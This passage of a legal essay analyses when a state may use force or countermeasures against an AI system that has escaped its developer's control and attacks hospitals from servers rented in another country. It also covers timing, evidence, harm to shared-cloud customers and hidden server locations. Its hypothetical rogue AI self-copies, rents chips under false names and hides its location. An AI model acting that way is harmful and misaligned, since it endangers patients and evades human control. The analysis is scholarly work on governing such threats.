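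The International Court of Justice has at least treated intention as relevant to whether an armed attack has occurred, though A would want to argue that it is irrelevant. International Law Blog (2026) supports A, reading the Nicaragua judgment as a test of scale and effects that leaves intentions out, but this reading is too strong. The Court said in that judgment that it could hardly tell whether some cross-border incursions were armed attacks because it knew so little about their circumstances and possible motives. In 2003, in a dispute between Iran and the United States over attacks on shipping, it noted that nobody had shown that the mine which damaged the tanker *Bridgeton* was laid with the specific intention of harming American ships.

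The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an armed attack requires intention when they considered an espionage operation that unexpectedly causes serious damage to critical infrastructure. The majority thought intention irrelevant and looked only at scale and effects, though they expected that the victim would find it very hard to show that force was a necessary response. The others would not call the operation an armed attack but accepted that the victim could take measures against its effects. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines intention and causation under the ban on force, where there is a similar dispute.

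State practice after accidents points the other way from the Tallinn majority. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and Poland did not treat it as an armed attack. This is only mild evidence, because the damage was limited and Ukraine was a friendly country. There was also nothing left to stop, unlike in the case of an AI system that is still attacking hospitals after six hours.

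The best argument for leaving intention out is that self-defence exists to stop harm, and a patient is in the same danger whether or not someone ordered the attack. But harm alone does not make an armed attack. If a badly built dam in B collapsed and drowned a town in A, nobody would call that an armed attack, however many people died. An AI system differs from a dam in that it picks targets and changes its methods when a defence blocks it, and to the victim it looks much like a human intruder. Its behaviour does not by itself show, however, that it is the kind of attacker Article 51 covers. Some of the experts who accepted that private groups can launch armed attacks doubted that a lone individual could. They would presumably have had at least as much doubt about a program with no individual behind it.

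### The customer and the developer

If the customer in B ordered the attacks, the AI system is a weapon and the customer is the attacker. A then faces only the existing disputes over whether self-defence is allowed against private attackers and, if so, whether one person is enough. The Dutch government's position would add a practical obstacle, because it requires convincing proof that a particular state or organised group conducted or controlled the attack, and A does not know the customer's name.

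Suppose instead that the customer was careless and lost control. Domestic lawyers have met the same difficulty in the Hugging Face case. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's computer crime law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a harmful system. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* discusses negligence claims under American law. Clearer liability rules would determine who compensates A's hospitals, but not whether A may use force, because a person can be liable for a disaster without having attacked anyone.

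The developer is an even less likely attacker if it merely released a model that a stranger then ran. Bombing its offices in a third country would not stop the copies in B, so it would not meet the requirement that force in self-defence be necessary. If the developer still operates the system, it may be able to shut it down, and A would have to ask it to do so before claiming that force was the only option left.

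States already disagree about whether self-defence covers attacks by non-state actors, and extending it to an attack with no human attacker would also be disputed. France and Brazil would reject the claim even if the attacker were human, because no state was responsible. The United States might accept it, since its definition of armed attack depends mainly on consequences. It is unclear whether most other governments would, and A would be unwise to rely on self-defence to justify a missile strike. The plea of necessity does not require an attacker, so it fits the deletion better.

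### Blum and Goldberg on entry and compensation

Blum and Goldberg accept that self-defence gives a state limited leeway to use force against private attackers abroad, but argue that its permission to enter the host state's territory comes from necessity. The host has not attacked anyone, so the victim cannot be defending itself against the host. Arimatsu would also let necessity excuse the border crossing, but would reserve Article 51 for attacks by states. She expects the conditions of necessity to restrict the use of force more than self-defence does.

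Blum and Goldberg borrow from the Anglo-American law of private necessity. In the textbook case, decided in Minnesota in 1910, a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm. The waves drove it against the dock, and the court held that the owner had to pay for the damage although the crew had acted sensibly. By the same reasoning, Blum and Goldberg argue, a state that enters the territory of a host *unable* to stop an attack must compensate the host for the harm it causes, apart from harm to legitimate targets. They do not extend this duty to a host that was merely unwilling. They add that fairness may require payment for the entry itself, which they regard as a justified violation of sovereignty.

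Their distinction corrects a weakness in the doctrine, which in its usual form treats a government that shelters attackers the same as one that tried and failed to stop them. It would also give A a reason to choose the least destructive option, because A would have to pay for any damage to the neighbouring customers' machines. The rented chips are harder to classify because they are the means of the attack but belong to a data centre that has done nothing wrong.

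If the analogy with private law holds throughout, it would also limit what B may do. In 1908 a Vermont court held a dock owner liable because his employee had untied a boat that was sheltering from a storm. By the same reasoning, B would have no right to block a justified entry. A government might accept that rule for a boat in a storm, but is unlikely to accept it for a foreign missile. Vidmar's view of necessity would let the government shoot the missile down.

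## How early, and on what evidence, may a state act?

Even if every dispute about private attackers and AI systems without an owner were resolved in A's favor, A would still have to show that it did not act too early and that its evidence was good enough. The timing is easy to justify in the hospital case because the attacks are under way. It is much harder to justify if A wants to use force before the system has hurt anyone.

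### Three views on timing

Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest view, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. The attack need not have done any damage yet, so a state may shoot down a missile in flight.

Other lawyers also allow force against an imminent attack. They rely on the letters that Britain and the United States exchanged after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline*. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". When he repeated the test in 1842, the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted it but argued that Britain had met it. The letters are weaker authority on how early a state may act than their fame suggests, because the rebels whom the *Caroline* supplied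 were already fighting.

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that lawyers still debate whether customary law allows anticipatory self-defence. If it does, he would require the expected attack to be unavoidable and so imminent that there is no time to try anything else.

The "last window of opportunity" test depends less on how soon the attack will come. Rule 73 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* allows self-defence if a cyber armed attack "occurs or is imminent". Most of the manual's experts thought an attack was imminent once the attacker was clearly committed to it and the victim would lose the chance to defend itself effectively unless it acted. An attack could therefore be imminent weeks before it happened.

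Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published similar principles in 2012. Under them, whether an attack is imminent depends on how immediate and how likely it is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the victim is likely to get another chance to act with less damage to others. The victim needs a reasonable and objective basis for thinking an attack is imminent, but need not know where it will take place or what form it will take. Britain, Australia and the United States have endorsed these factors. Critics such as the law professor Kevin Jon Heller deny that the last-window test is law.

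Preventive force goes beyond all of these views because it targets a danger that may form later, for example when a rival is acquiring a weapon that it might one day use. Roscini finds no basis for it in Article 51 or in the general practice of states. The Tallinn experts also rejected it against a state that had not decided to attack, even if that state was hostile and had devastating cyber capabilities.

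### The record of preventive force

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to make bombs and that the reactor would soon start operating, after which an air strike would spread radioactive material over the city. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Britain's ambassador said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which Webster's test requires. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for the resolution, but her only objection was that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The vote is therefore strong evidence that the Council considered the attack unlawful, but slightly weaker evidence that every member rejected preventive force in principle.

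The United States came closest to claiming a general right of prevention in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. The strategy argued that governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States might act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". A UN panel of senior figures replied in 2004 that a state could act alone against an imminent attack but should take a more distant threat to the Security Council. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had breached a ceasefire resolution, rather than by relying on this doctrine, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out.

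On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and Israeli officials described the attack as a last chance to stop Iran from getting a bomb. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States claimed collective self-defence of Israel in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), which referred to Iran's "potential development of a nuclear weapon". The United States relied on past attacks by Iran and allied militias, including the hundreds of missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024, and did not call an Iranian attack imminent.

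Other governments divided largely along political lines. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, called the strikes on Iran a violation of international law. President Emmanuel Macron of France, a G7 member, said that the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared the aim of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon.

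The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026, which killed Iran's supreme leader. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had ended a round of nuclear talks by agreeing to continue, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. The United States argued in its UN mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that any assessment of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, and it called the campaign the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". A legal statement of 21 April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), repeats this argument.

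If a single war had continued since Iran's earlier attacks, the United States would not need a new attack, actual or imminent, to justify using force. Just Security calls the claim of a continuing war a red herring, since the United States had not shown that it or Israel had suffered an armed attack by Iran. That may dismiss the claim too quickly, given Iran's missile attacks in 2024, and lawyers generally accept that a victim may act to stop the next attack in a continuing campaign. But the requirement of necessity applies throughout a conflict, so the United States would still have to show that it needed to use force in February 2026, while talks were going on.

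Iran told the Security Council that justifications based on a "preventive attack" or an "imminent threat" were unfounded, L'Orient Today reported. France, Germany and Britain urged Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. International lawyer Davit Khachatryan warns in the Center for International Policy's article that this reasoning has no limit, because it would apply to any state that a powerful neighbour thinks might become dangerous.

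Both American letters tie the future danger from Iran to attacks that Iran had already made or supported, and neither claims a right to use force solely because of what Iran might do later. A state that wanted to strike a foreign AI project with no such history would have a weaker claim than the United States made in either year.

### Three AI situations

The table applies these views to three situations. It covers only timing, and assumes that the expected harm would be grave enough and that an AI system or its operator can count as an attacker.

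| Situation | Force only after an attack begins | Force against an imminent attack | Last window of opportunity | Preventive force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system is attacking hospitals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A system has escaped its developer's control but harmed nobody | Not allowed | Only if it is about to attack and nothing else can stop it | Only if an attack is clearly coming and this is the last chance to stop it | Probably allowed |
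| A rival's training run might produce a dangerous system | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

When an attack is under way, lawyers usually presume that peaceful means will not stop it. That presumption is weak in the hospital case, because A could delete the copies without using force. If the copies stopped attacking after six hours, A would also need evidence that they were likely to attack again. Otherwise a missile strike would be an armed reprisal, which is unlawful.

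The escaped system is the hardest of the three to classify. The Tallinn experts thought that a logic bomb, which goes off by itself when some condition is met, can be an imminent attack if the condition is likely to occur, but that malware that waits for a command is only a capability until someone decides to use it. If A found instructions in the system's files to disable hospital networks at midnight, the system would resemble a logic bomb. If it was only copying itself and renting more chips, A would know that it was dangerous but not that it was going to attack.

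The Tallinn test would not allow A to act merely because it was about to lose its last chance to stop the copying, since the test also requires a clear commitment to attack. A last chance is not enough for the plea of necessity either. Bethlehem's factors are more flexible, because a very large potential harm counts in favour of acting, but A would still need an objective basis for expecting an attack.

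Suppose that B's national laboratory is training a model, and A fears what the finished model could do. A might argue that it has to destroy the data centre before training ends, because anyone who holds the finished model can copy it within minutes. Israel made a similar argument for its strike on Osirak, but the Council condemned the strike. Osirak would at least have been a known means of making material for bombs, whereas it may be impossible to know what a model can do until it exists. Corn and Jensen likewise found it extremely unlikely that a rival's AI research could itself be an armed attack. Some strategists propose deterring such projects by threatening sabotage, but the ban on force also covers threats of force.

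The answer could change if B announced that it would use the model to attack A as soon as the model was ready. B would then be committed to an attack, and A could argue about when its last chance to prevent it would come. A hostile relationship and a fast-growing AI programme are not such a commitment.

### When an attack takes minutes

AI strengthens the case for acting early. If a system can disable a hospital network in ten minutes, a government that waits for the first sign of trouble has only ten minutes to trace the source, contact the host state and choose a response. Webster's test seems to fit, since the government would have almost no time to deliberate.

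But A's analysts would have the same ten minutes to rule out a hijacked machine, a false trail and an authorised security test. The faster the threat, the more likely A is to act on a guess, and if the guess is wrong, A may bomb people who had nothing to do with the attack.

A missile might well arrive after a ten-minute attack had ended, and A could then justify the strike only by the danger of another attack. Blocking traffic or isolating a network takes much less time, so a defence that A can use without force is often the better preparation for an attack that lasts only minutes.

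Hayward (2017) concludes in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the cyber attacks most likely to count as armed attacks are also the ones a state is most likely to detect well in advance, which is another reason for patience. That was more reassuring in 2017, when skilled people had to prepare them. An AI system that finds and exploits a weakness by itself may leave fewer signs, though a large operation still needs chips and network access that somebody might notice.

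### Could a better forecast replace imminence?

Grimal and Pollard draw a much more radical conclusion from advances in AI. Their *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) would let a future AI system authorise defensive action against a threat that is not imminent. By "embodied" AI they mean an intelligent robot, though their argument depends on its ability to make predictions.

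The usual objection to early force is that a state with years to spare cannot say that force is its last resort. Grimal and Pollard answer that the state should apply this test to the time of the predicted attack. Suppose that in 2021 a system predicts an attack in 2029. The state would ask whether force would be the last resort in 2029, not whether it is necessary in 2021. If the system had worked through every possible sequence of moves, as a chess engine tries to, and found that events had passed the point of no return, the state could act at once.

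They propose a test in three phases:

1. The system verifies that there is a real threat of grave force.
2. It assesses necessity at the future moment when the attack would come.
3. It checks that the target is a lawful military one, that the harm to civilians would not be excessive, and what would happen after the fighting, including whether anyone could repair the damage.

The paper argues that acting earlier would protect civilians better than waiting, because a state that holds back until the missiles are in the air may have little left to defend and can only retaliate. In its main example, which is milder than an air strike, the system would use propaganda to weaken a hostile government, perhaps to the point where other people used force against it. The paper raises the question of direct force but does not settle it. It admits that the number of real-world variables may be infinite,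 that people may not understand how the system reached its answer, and that two such systems might try to bluff each other.

Roscini replies that this confuses probability with certainty. Chess has two players and fixed rules, while a political crisis depends on many people who can change their minds. A forecasting system would also have little data to learn from, because armed attacks since 1945 have been relatively few and their circumstances vary enormously. Even if the forecast were certain, a state warned eight years before an attack would have that time to prevent it peacefully.

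The last point seems decisive. If a strike in 2021 can change what happens in 2029, so might a treaty, a change of government or a better defence. The system's output would therefore have to establish that none of these alternatives would work.

Forecasts of rare events are also less reliable than they seem. If real attacks come once in ten years, a warning system that catches every one but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand will give between three and four false alarms for every true one, so nearly four alarms in five will be wrong. The problem is worse for training runs, because nobody has a record of dangerous systems from which to estimate these rates.

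### What must the acting state prove?

The leading case on evidence is *Oil Platforms*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2003. American forces had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The Court held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for the attacks because it was claiming self-defence. The Americans had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

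In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice did not define the standard of proof, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised it for that, but the standard it applied was demanding. The Court also held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves the acting state no "measure of discretion". It noted that the United States had complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that the United States had not thought attacking them necessary.

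A is in a similar position to the United States. Traces in its hospitals' logs may show which AI system attacked, much as the serial numbers showed who had made the mines. They may not show who was running the system, or that the attack came from this data centre. A should also identify the data centre in its request to B, since a general complaint about hacking would leave A open to the Court's criticism.

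### Honest mistakes

Suppose state A strikes and then learns that the attacks came from somewhere else. If Article 51 requires an actual armed attack, A has broken the law however careful it was. The alternative is to excuse an honest and reasonable mistake.

In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several governments, including those of Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability. The law professor Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law may excuse honest and objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions. The Tallinn experts would likewise judge a state by the information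 it had at the time.

This leniency fits badly with *Oil Platforms*. It is also odd that A could be liable for deleting the wrong files as a countermeasure, where an honest mistake is no excuse, but not for bombing the wrong building in self-defence. Limiting the excuse to split-second reactions reduces the problem, because a government that has had six hours to check could not easily rely on it.

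### When a machine makes the judgement

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways AI can enter a decision to use force. An automated defence may respond by itself, or a system may advise people who still decide. Erskine and Miller warn that people tend to defer to a computer's recommendations, so a system that only advises can come close to making the decision.

Deeks considers a scenario in which a state's automated, armed underwater vehicles mistake two foreign warships on lawful passage for attackers and sink them. She thinks the state should probably be held responsible unless it acted in good faith and with objectively reasonable care, which includes good training data and thorough testing. She would add very high confidence levels, attempts by friendly hackers to break the system, and trials against a rival AI system. If other governments think these measures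 go beyond reasonable care, she would have them adopt a stricter standard of caution for such weapons.

In another of her scenarios, two states' vehicles meet at sea. One side's use of sonar leads to jamming, then warning shots, then missiles, although no person on either side wanted a fight. Deeks thinks neither state could easily plead that this was unforeseeable now that such vehicles are becoming common. If A set an automated system to strike back at the source of cyber attacks, it could not easily plead that hitting the wrong target was unforeseeable either, since attackers often work through other people's machines.

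Roscini thinks AI could advise a state by estimating whether measures short of force would stop an attack, or how much damage a strike would do. Because a state must use the information reasonably available to it, having such tools may raise the standard it has to meet. But he doubts that programmers can turn ideas such as reasonableness into code, and an opaque recommendation is hard to reconcile with a requirement that is "strict and objective". A report of a 90% likelihood of attack would arguably not be enough; the system would at least have to give the grounds for its estimate.

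During the Cold War, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Grimal and Pollard mention the incident but argue that the law should not assume future machines will be as unreliable as old ones. That is fair, but someone would still need to be able to check an improved machine. In the hospital case, the best evidence would be the copies themselves and their logs, so if A destroys the building, it may also destroy the only proof that it chose the right one.

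## How much harm to other users of a shared cloud is lawful?

Even if A has found the right building and has a good legal ground for acting, the rule of proportionality in international law limits the harm it may do to others who rely on the building. Self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict each have their own test of proportionality, and harm to the 4,000 other customers counts differently in each.

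### How customers share a building

A cloud provider rents out computing power rather than particular machines. Its software divides one physical server among several customers and stops them from reading each other's data. Someone with the right access can therefore end one customer's programs and leave the rest running. A missile cannot do that, because only software separates the customers. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) points out that military and civilian data may share hardware in the same way.

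Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and divide each region into availability zones of one or more data centres. Customers can keep copies of their work in several zones or regions. When the software company Kong lost several zones in the Middle East in March 2026, it moved its services to a backup region and soon restored almost all of them, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers of the database company MongoDB who had data only in Bahrain could not recover it, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*.

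Losing a data center does the most harm to customers who keep everything in it, which may well include an ambulance service. It does much less harm to customers with copies elsewhere, such as an AI system that copies itself. State A could cut off State B's ambulance dispatch while the AI's attacks continued from another country. Measures broad enough to reach every copy would do far more damage. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) calculates that using electromagnetic pulses against electronics across a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 nuclear explosions in space, which could also wreck power grids.

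### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, soon after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. It was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026).

At about 4:30 p.m. on 1 March, objects hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Early on 2 March, a zone in Bahrain lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the Emirates directly and that another had struck close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and firefighting water did further damage. Two of the three Emirati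 zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to the status messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The outages affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

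A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services could withstand (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September the company announced that it could not restore data customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then.

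Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards attacked the data centres because they supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran claimed that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms this claim. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. The Intercept reported that on 11 March an Iranian news agency listed dozens more facilities in the region as suitable targets, including some that belong to Microsoft and Google.

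### Three tests of proportionality

| Ground for acting | What the test limits | What it is measured against | How other customers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The scale and length of the force | What is needed to end the attack | Not directly, though they probably bear on the assessment |
| Countermeasures | The burden on the host state | The injury that the host state's wrong caused | As part of that burden |
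| Armed conflict | Expected harm to civilians and civilian objects | The military advantage expected from the attack | If they die, are injured or suffer physical damage; loss of service alone is disputed |

Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state acting in self-defence may use more force than its attacker did if it needs that much to end the attack. The International Court of Justice has also compared the response with the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, it found a large American naval operation out of proportion to the mining of one warship, which had not sunk and whose crew had all survived. A should therefore expect a court to consider how badly its hospitals suffered as well as what it needed to do to end the attack.

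Under either approach, the missile is unlawful if deleting the copies would end the attack. It is also hard to defend if copies in other countries would carry on without interruption. If the shutdown is force, A could defend it only if A had no way into the rented machines, and only while the danger lasted. The usual statement of the test does not mention the customers. But the Court said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states must consider the environment when judging whether force is necessary and proportionate, and it would be odd if harm to people counted for less.

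Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The arbitrators in the Air France dispute thought that any comparison of the measure with the injury could at best be approximate.

A has to compare its measure with the injury B caused, which may be smaller than the total damage to A's hospitals. If B's only wrong was a failure to act, its share of the harm arguably begins when it should have acted, so damage from the first hours of the attacks would not count. The deletion would still pass easily, because one customer loses the service that is doing the damage. The shutdown is doubtful. An afternoon's outage for 4,000 businesses might be commensurate with hospitals turning away emergency patients, but if B's ambulances also stop, A is endangering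 the same interest it wants to protect. This test does not apply to the missile, because it is a use of force.

### When is a mixed-use data centre a lawful target?

In armed conflict, the comparison begins only once an attacker has shown that its target is a military objective. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, applies this definition to the strikes in the Gulf. Iran is not a party to the 1977 treaty that contains the definition, but the definition binds Iran as customary law.

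A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs targeting software contributes to military action. To be a target, a particular building must itself serve the military or be certain to do so later, so Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon would not make every Amazon building a target. A data centre is also not a target merely because it trained a military AI model before the war. But Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre could become one while it was fine-tuning a model for current operations.

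Backup copies do not prevent a building from being a military objective. UNIDIR would ignore them when judging whether destroying the building offers a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that destroying it still offers an advantage, but only a small one if the enemy can use its copies elsewhere. A smaller amount of civilian harm would then count as excessive.

The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public information that any military was using these data centres. If no military was using them or almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful. They also criticise a version of the Iranian statement that says the attack was meant "to identify" the centres' military role, since an attacker has to know this beforehand. That criticism depends on the translation, because The Intercept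 understood the aim as highlighting the role. Klonowska and Schmitt themselves doubt that identification was the real motive.

Moffet and Travers go further in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* and consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. That conclusion is plausible but harder to support on the public record. The presumption of civilian status can make an attack unlawful, but a war crime also requires proof of what the attackers knew and intended. Moffet and Travers are more cautious about the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran, about which they say there is too little information.

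Suppose an army uses a few racks in a building full of civilian servers. On the usual view, the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers when weighing civilian harm against military advantage, at least when an attacker cannot hit the military part separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them. For a building with 4,000 customers, this disagreement could decide whether a strike was lawful. The ICRC's view is more convincing, because sharing a building with the army does not make a dentist's appointment system any more useful to it.

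Even those who count civilian losses exclude inconvenience, such as trouble with a banking app. They do count the deaths of patients whose medical service lost its servers, if the attacker could have foreseen those deaths. Lawyers disagree about whether a system that merely stops working counts, and whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data was not. On their view, the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain, perhaps the most lasting civilian harm from the strikes, would not count unless it led to physical harm.

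### Why the hospital case does not fit the test

A building can be a military objective only in a war, and only if it supports the enemy's military action. State A is not at war with State B, and nothing suggests that B's armed forces use the data centre. An armed conflict with a private group requires an organised armed group and violence of some intensity. A customer who rents chips is not such a group, and a program that has escaped its owner is even less like one. The AI system may be dangerous, but it does not contribute to any party's military action.

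Klonowska and Schmitt explain that Iran began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them, whatever its reasons. By the same reasoning, a missile strike by A would begin an armed conflict with B, and the law of armed conflict would govern the strike. The data centre would be a civilian object because B's forces do not use it, so A would break that law with its first missile. A successful claim of self-defence would not make the strike lawful, because the law of armed conflict binds attacker and victim equally.

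A may not bomb a building from which a program is killing patients, although a state at war may bomb one that helps the enemy plan its supply routes. This may seem perverse, but the wartime rule tolerates many civilian deaths as long as they are not excessive, and extending that tolerance to every peacetime emergency would be dangerous. The answer would change if B's army were using the AI system to fight A, because the machines would then contribute to B's military action.

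### What precautions does the acting state owe?

In war, an attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Those who count harm to the civilian parts of a mixed-use building would also require the attacker to consider more precise means, such as a cyber operation against the military's data or a strike on one part of the building. Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, reading Rule 112 of the Tallinn Manual as making a cyberattack on a whole data centre indiscriminate if the attacker could have hit the military servers alone. They add that a physical strike can be that selective only if the military servers are housed separately. Extending their reading from cyberattacks to missiles needs more argument, because an army that cannot get into the network may have no narrower option. A missile strike would be much harder to justify if the army could have used a cyber operation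 instead.

States must also protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces keep their data out of commercial data centres or, failing that, away from buildings that serve hospitals and banks. Moffet and Travers compare a data centre with both military and civilian users to a munitions factory in a residential area, and would require physical separation of military and civilian systems. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires this. Providers may find separation hard, because they often sell the same service to soldiers and civilians.

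These wartime duties do not strictly apply to A's deletion, but A would have to do much the same to show that its measure was necessary or commensurate. Before it acts, it should find out which customers share the machines and whether any of them run emergency services. The data centre is the obvious place to ask, though it may not have all the information. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is "often technically opaque, even to providers themselves". A's operators should stop the copies and leave the shared network alone, and someone should be ready to restart anything the operation disrupts by mistake.

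The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable marker that would identify the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations much as a red cross identifies an ambulance. Hickey and colleagues report that a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. A could look for such markers but could not assume that a system without one was unimportant.

A warning would protect the other customers better than any of this. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to warn civilians when circumstances permit. After the first zone failed in Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to leave, which gave most of them time to move before the second zone failed. But the AI system, or whoever controls it, could use the same warning to move the system elsewhere. A might warn only the ambulance service, but the service's staff would want to know the reason.

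### Customers in other countries

Suppose the servers in the building in B also hold State D's tax records and run the booking system of a hospital in D. If A shuts the building down, it harms D, which has no part in the dispute. Neither B's consent nor a countermeasure against B excuses A's conduct towards D. The International Law Commission's commentary on self-defence leaves open how self-defence affects third states. A could plead necessity against D, but it would then have to respect D's essential interests as well as B's.

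A needs an excuse only if it has breached an obligation it owes to D, and many losses in D will not involve such a breach. If companies in D lose a day's sales, the effect on D is indirect and probably does not breach its rights. D has a better claim if its government cannot collect taxes, because A has then interfered with a governmental function. It is unsettled whether sovereignty protects records that a state keeps in another country, but collecting taxes is D's function wherever the servers are. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. That agreement binds Luxembourg but not a state like A, so Estonia would have to base a complaint against A on general international law.

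If A has breached an obligation to D and has no excuse, it owes D full reparation for the harm it caused, apart from losses that are too remote. Some losses might be unforeseeable because A did not know about D's records, but that argument would be weak if A never asked the data centre who its customers were. A arguably also has a duty to warn D, by analogy with Albania's duty to warn ships about mines in the Corfu Channel, since A would know of a danger it was about to create. No court has extended the duty that far.

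Private customers in D would usually have to rely on their contracts with the provider. Hickey and colleagues explain that contracts often excuse a company from performing after extraordinary events such as war, and that the outcome depends on the wording. A clause that lists war might not cover a covert shutdown in peacetime, and the provider might be unable to prove that A was responsible.

If the data centre's owner is a company from D, it may also have a claim against B under an investment treaty. These treaties typically require a host state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments from harm, and they may let the investor sue that state before an international tribunal. The owner could argue that B ignored a warning about the AI system and so exposed the building to A's operation. B might then have to pay for damage that A did, unless a national security exception in the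 treaty applied.

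## What if the servers' location is unknown?

State A could ask the data centre about its other customers only because it knew where the servers were. If the attacker hides the servers, A may not know which country they are in, a situation lawyers call loss of location. Without knowing the country, A has no government to ask for consent or help.

### How a location gets lost

Tor, the best-known anonymity network, sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, usually three. It encrypts the traffic in layers, so that each computer can identify only the ones next to it in the chain. A website can also run behind Tor, which hides the site's location from its visitors and theirs from the site. An encrypted tunnel, such as a commercial VPN, makes an attack appear to come from wherever the tunnel ends. Resold hosting hides machines behind a series of contracts. For example, a data centre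 leases equipment to one company, which rents it to a reseller, which rents it to a customer who may have given a false name. Public registers show who holds an internet address, but they don't reliably show where the machine using it is.

Cloud providers can also unintentionally make a system's location harder to determine. In a 2017 dispute over an American search warrant, Google explained that its network splits files into pieces and moves them automatically between data centres. A piece could move to another country between the day a judge signed the warrant and the day Google received it. Computing jobs can move too, because a customer's software can save a job and restart it in another region where chips are cheaper.

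An AI system that copied itself would be even harder to find. Each copy might rent chips under a different name and connect by a different route, so finding one would not lead A to the others.

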